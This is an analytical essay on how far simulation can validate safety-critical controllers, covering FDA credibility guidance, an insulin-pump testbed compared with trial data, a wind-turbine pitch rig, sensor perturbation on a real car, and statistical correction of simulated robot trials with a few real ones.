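The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), finalized that November, recommends a "risk-informed" way to judge whether a model is credible enough for a device application. In the draft, the agency had complained that applications "often lack a clear rationale for why models can be considered credible" for their purpose (reported in Lenz, 2022, under the same title).

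According to Mezher's *Computational modeling and simulation* (2022), the draft set out nine steps and drew heavily on V&V 40, a standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Under this approach, a manufacturer first states the question the model should help answer and the model's exact role, called its context of use. The manufacturer then judges the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much weight the simulation carries in the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the risk, the stronger the evidence of verification and validation must be.

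A simulator's credibility depends on what it is used for. Suppose a developer uses one to choose which of three insulin controllers to try first in a hospital, with nurses present. Moderate evidence that the simulator is accurate may be enough, because other evidence will follow and staff can correct a bad choice. Now suppose the developer uses the same simulator to argue that a stuck sensor will not kill patients at home. The argument rests almost entirely on the simulation, because nobody can stage the fault in people. Since an error could be fatal, this use needs the strongest evidence that the simulator is accurate under sensor faults, but there is less evidence for those conditions than for any others.

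According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, the FDA's guidance covers models built on physics or known mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models. It would therefore apply to a glucose simulator made of equations but not to a neural network trained to imitate patients. It also does not tell a manufacturer how to validate the learned controller itself.

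### Five patients from a six-month trial

*Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) compares simulated glucose with records of real patients. The testbed joins two patient simulators, Glucosym and UVA/Padova, to two hand-designed controllers and a program that injects faults. The records came from a six-month trial of 168 patients, of whom 112 used an automated insulin system and 56 used a pump with a glucose monitor.

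They tested the patient models first. For five patients chosen at random, they used ten days of records to estimate the model's settings, such as sensitivity to insulin, and kept the other 170 days for testing. They then fed the recorded insulin doses into the simulators and compared the simulated glucose with the patient's recorded glucose. In the example they show, the two curves stay close for six hours and separate over the next six. They attribute the separation to activity and food that were not included in the simulation.

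Across all five patients, Glucosym came close to the real distribution of glucose values, including highs and lows. UVA/Padova, which the regulator has accepted, bunched its values between 100 and 300 mg/dL and reproduced the extremes poorly. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its more complex model is harder to fit to a patient. Whatever the cause, a tester counting dangerous lows needs the low values that UVA/Padova reproduced poorly.

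They also fed the trial's glucose readings to the two controllers and compared the computed doses with those the patients' pumps had given. They cite a mean squared error of 0.00397 for OpenAPS, one of the controllers, as evidence that the testbed reasonably approximates real devices. That error is small only because the doses are small. The recorded doses averaged 0.061, with a standard deviation of 0.051, so a controller that ignored glucose and always gave the average dose would have had a lower error of 0.051², or 0.0026. OpenAPS follows a different algorithm from the trial's pumps, so the disagreement does not show a fault in OpenAPS, but the figure does not validate the testbed either.

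Finally, they closed the loop:

| Share of time (%) | Clinical trial | Glucosym with OpenAPS | UVA/Padova with basal-bolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–180 mg/dL | 66.18 | 93.49 | 79.46 |
| Above 180 | 32.07 | 3.95 | 20.16 |
| Below 70 | 1.75 | 2.56 | 0.05 |
| Below 54 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Zhou and colleagues take the high figures for OpenAPS as a sign of a better controller, but part of the gain may come from easier conditions in the simulator. The patients, the controller and the daily routine all differ between the simulation and the trial, and the team lists models of meals and activity among its future improvements. To separate the causes, a tester could run the trial's algorithm on the virtual patients and check whether time in range is near 66%.

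The last column is more worrying. Zhou and colleagues consider its controller similar to the one in the trial, yet its virtual patients spent about a sixteenth as much time below 54 mg/dL as the real patients did. A safety test on this combination could miss most severe lows even with no fault injected.

The comparison supports the modest claim that a simulator with settings fitted to a patient can follow that patient's glucose for some hours and, in Glucosym's case, reproduce how often glucose is high or low. The comparison did not involve any failed sensors. The 882-run injection grid was a separate experiment with no clinical records for comparison.

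### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Zhou and colleagues paired each fault type with recalls of real devices, but the injected faults often only loosely resemble the recalled failures. One recall concerned a receiver that could freeze on its start-up screen, so patients got no glucose values or alerts. The testbed represents this by holding the last value. A real controller might detect that data had stopped and reduce the insulin, whereas a held value would look like stable glucose. In another recall, a meter shut itself off at readings above 1,023 mg/dL, and the corresponding injected fault sets a variable to zero. A controller that treated the zero as a real reading would stop the insulin of a patient who urgently needed it.

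A third recall concerned hydroxyurea, a cancer drug that can make a monitor read too high. The corresponding simulated fault adds a constant 32 or 64 mg/dL to the reading, but in a patient the error would presumably rise and fall with the amount of drug in the body.

Real faults can also depend on what the patient is doing. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) lists noise spikes, signal dropouts, miscalibration, and pressure on the sensor, as when a patient lies on it in bed. A pressure fault is therefore most likely at night, when the patient is also least likely to notice low glucose. A test suite that draws fault start times at random would not reproduce this timing.

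A tester could make a fault model more realistic by recording a monitor's readings alongside laboratory measurements of blood glucose, extracting the errors from stretches where the two disagree badly, and adding those errors to the simulated readings. This would preserve the errors' shape and timing, but it would not show how they would have developed if a controller had acted on the faulty readings.

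### A corrupted sensor on a real machine

Researchers can feed false sensor readings to a controller running a real machine, but not to one treating a patient. Dallabona and colleagues did this with a wind turbine pitch system, which turns a blade about its long axis to regulate how much force it takes from the wind, in *Nonlinear Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbine Pitch Systems* (2026). Their test rig was a full-size hydraulic pitch system from a 3-megawatt turbine, with a second cylinder pushing back in place of the wind. They tuned 14 controllers, none of them learned, in a detailed simulator and then moved each one to the rig unchanged.

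With healthy sensors, all 14 controllers kept the blade angle under control on the rig, so the simulator was good enough for tuning. It was less reliable for ranking them, because several tracked the target angle better than the standard industrial controller in simulation, but only some of those did so on the rig. The team's explanations include wear, imperfect stiffness and operation close to the end of the cylinder's travel.

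The researchers simulated 25 faults, but they could not reproduce most of them, such as leaks and extra friction, on the rig without damaging it. They could reproduce a sensor fault with a single line of software, which multiplied the measured blade angle by 0.93 before it reached the controller. To get a reading of 10 degrees, the controller then had to turn the blade to 10 / 0.93, or about 10.75 degrees.

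The simulated and experimental results agreed well on the main effect. For the controller shown in detail, the true tracking error followed a similar course in both. Performance calculated from the faulty reading looked almost normal, and for some controllers even better than without the fault, so the hardware results confirm why safety has to be scored on the true state. The match was weaker for rapid jitter in the control signal, which worsened more on the rig than in simulation.

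This pattern suggests that a simulated fault is easier to trust when its effect follows from arithmetic than when it depends on physical details that are hard to model. Tracking error follows almost from arithmetic, since any controller that relies on a reading 7% too low will overshoot by about 7.5%. In simulation, faults in the angle sensor raised the tracking error of all 14 controllers to between 6.5 and 6.9 times the standard controller's fault-free level. Jitter is harder to model because it depends on friction, delays and stiffness. The size of an insulin overdose can be calculated from the false reading, but how low the patient's glucose goes depends on physiology.

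The rig also depended partly on the simulator, which accounts for some of the agreement between their results. The target angles and wind loads were recorded from the simulated fault runs, and a simulated acceleration stood in for the inertia of the missing blade. The controller and cylinder interacted in a real loop, but the interaction between blade and wind was only replayed from the recordings.

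### A real car with corrupted cameras

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, corrupted the live sensor data of a car on a public street. They collected 72 ways of degrading camera images or the point clouds from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They applied these first to recorded data, and then used the ones that could be computed fast enough on a Volkswagen driving at 20 kilometers per hour past parked cars. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steers directly from camera images, and the other used LiDAR to detect obstacles and conventional software to plan a path around them.

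The recorded data gave only a rough idea of what would happen on the road. For the camera system, the rank correlation between the change in predicted steering and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. None of the five most harmful cases in the recordings were among the five most harmful on the road. For LiDAR, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, and two cases were in the top five on both lists.

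In some cases the recordings were misleading. Simulated raindrops changed the predicted steering eight times as much as a filter that kept only fine image detail. Yet the car completed the route with the raindrops at full strength, while with the filter it hit an obstacle after 96% of the route. One kind of noise around nearby vehicles left 94% of LiDAR detections intact, but every run with it ended in a collision. Detected vehicles sometimes disappeared for a few frames, which may have disrupted the path planner.

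Each perturbation had only one run at each strength tested, so some outcomes may be due to chance. The study compares road tests with recorded data, not with a closed-loop simulator, which might have predicted the failures better. Its results strongly support closed-loop testing, but they don't measure how accurate closed-loop simulators are.

The experiment also showed that realistic fault models can be too slow to use on a real car. One physics-based model of snow needed about 36 seconds for each LiDAR scan, far more than the 0.2 seconds the car could allow, so the team replaced such models with cruder ones that ran in time. A simulation can be paused while a detailed fault model runs, so it can include more realistic faults, though its physics is less realistic than a real car's.

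Training on artificial faults can make a controller sturdier even when the faults are not realistic enough to predict how often it will fail. After further training on artificially degraded images, the steering network completed all 12 runs on wet ground, with mud or raindrops on the windshield, or in low sun. The original network completed one of 12. Both networks had trained on the street where these runs took place, so the gain elsewhere could be smaller.

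### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

If a simulator is wrong by a steady amount, a few real trials can measure the error and correct a large simulated test. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, turned this idea into a method with a statistical guarantee. The tester draws n + N conditions at random, simulates them all, and also runs n of them, again chosen at random, in reality. With Y for a real result and f for the simulated result under the same condition:

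```
estimate = average of f over all n + N simulated trials
         + average of (Y − f) over the n paired trials
```

Testers can estimate a simulator's bias by running some conditions both in simulation and on the real robot. Suppose a robot fails in 8% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 conditions run both ways, it fails 12 times in reality and 7 times in simulation. The simulator underestimates the failure rate by 5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 13%.

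The gain in precision depends on how closely simulated and real results agree in each condition. If the simulated and real robots both failed in five of those 100 conditions, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the real trials alone. Without the simulator, the tester would need about 120 real trials to reach the same precision. Running more simulations beyond this point hardly helps, because precision is limited by the 100 pairs of simulated and real results.

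A simple formula shows when the method pays. With σ² for the variance of the results, assumed equal in simulation and reality, and ρ for their correlation:

```
real trials only:                    σ² / n
corrected, with many simulations:    2 × σ² × (1 − ρ) / n
```

The corrected estimate is better only if the correlation ρ is above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues tested robot arms that picked up toys and kitchen items, with 60 real trials per estimate. For one controller, the correlation was 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the average 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. For a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a fifth. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the second controller's correlation fell to −0.05 and the method no longer reduced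 the number of real trials needed.

To get these correlations, the researchers had to use the same random seed for the real and the simulated controller. They also had to average many simulated starts around each real starting position, because a difference of a centimeter could decide whether a grasp succeeded.

The guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, provided that results lie within known limits, all conditions come from the same distribution, and the real trials are a random selection from those conditions. The experiments did not fully meet the same-distribution requirement, because the extra simulated objects came from an online library and not from the 120 real objects. The team filtered out shapes that had no real counterpart, but the remaining library objects may still have been easier or harder on average than the real ones.

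For sensor faults, the main obstacle is selecting tests at random, because the most dangerous faults in a suite are too dangerous to test on a real car. If the tester stages only mild faults, the correction applies only to those, and the simulator may be far more wrong about severe ones.

A small set of paired trials cannot confirm a simulator's estimate of a rare failure rate. If a controller fails in 0.1% of conditions, 60 real trials have a 94% chance of showing no failure. If their 60 simulated twins show none either, the correction is zero, and the estimate equals the simulator's figure. But agreement in all 60 pairs only shows, with 95% confidence, that simulated and real outcomes differ in fewer than 4.9% of conditions. That bound is about 50 times the failure rate, and running more simulations would not lower it.

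A tester can learn more from a few real trials by comparing simulated and real values of a quantity that varies from trial to trial, such as the closest distance to an obstacle. For example, a drone could fly with small errors in its position readings and a wide safety margin, and the tester could use the measured distances to correct the simulated ones. These flights would show whether the simulator is biased when the drone stays well clear of obstacles. To apply the correction to collisions, the tester has to assume that the bias stays the same as the margin shrinks.

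### Can simulation approve a controller, or only reject one?

Some researchers hold that simulation can only weed out bad designs. According to *Diabetes Technology*, good results in a simulator do not guarantee good results in people, but simulations help to test extreme situations and the stability of an algorithm, and to rule out inefficient approaches. The FDA takes a more favorable view. It lists computer-based device testing among the uses of simulation in medical device applications (FDA, 2021), and it accepts results from the UVA/Padova simulator in place of an animal trial.

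The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "approval" can mean permission to run the next test or permission to sell the controller. The UVA/Padova simulator became established as a basis for the first kind of approval, where a human trial follows and can catch what the simulator missed.

A pass is stronger evidence of safety when fewer unsafe controllers pass. Suppose half of all candidates are safe, and 95% of the safe ones pass a simulated test. If 40% of the unsafe ones also pass, a pass raises the chance that a controller is safe from 50% to 70%, while a fail lowers it to 8%. This test is much more reliable for rejecting controllers than for approving them. These pass rates can differ between simulated tests. If only 2% of unsafe controllers passed, a pass would raise the chance to 98%, and the test could support approval.

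A simulator can also fail a good controller. In replayed traffic, for example, other vehicles don't react to the controlled car, so they can hit it when they would have avoided it in reality. A developer should therefore check what caused a simulated failure before discarding the design. An overdose that follows from a stuck glucose reading and a simple dosing rule is convincing on almost any model of the body, but a failure that appears only when glucose is below 20 mg/dL, or only on one graphics card, is not convincing.

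No one knows what share of unsafe insulin-delivery controllers pass simulated sensor-fault tests. Estimating it would require running those tests on commercial systems and comparing the results with what happened to patients when the systems' sensors failed. That comparison would need the patients' true glucose, which adverse-event reports seldom include. Until someone makes it, there is a much stronger case for rejecting a controller that fails a plausible fault than for approving one that passes.
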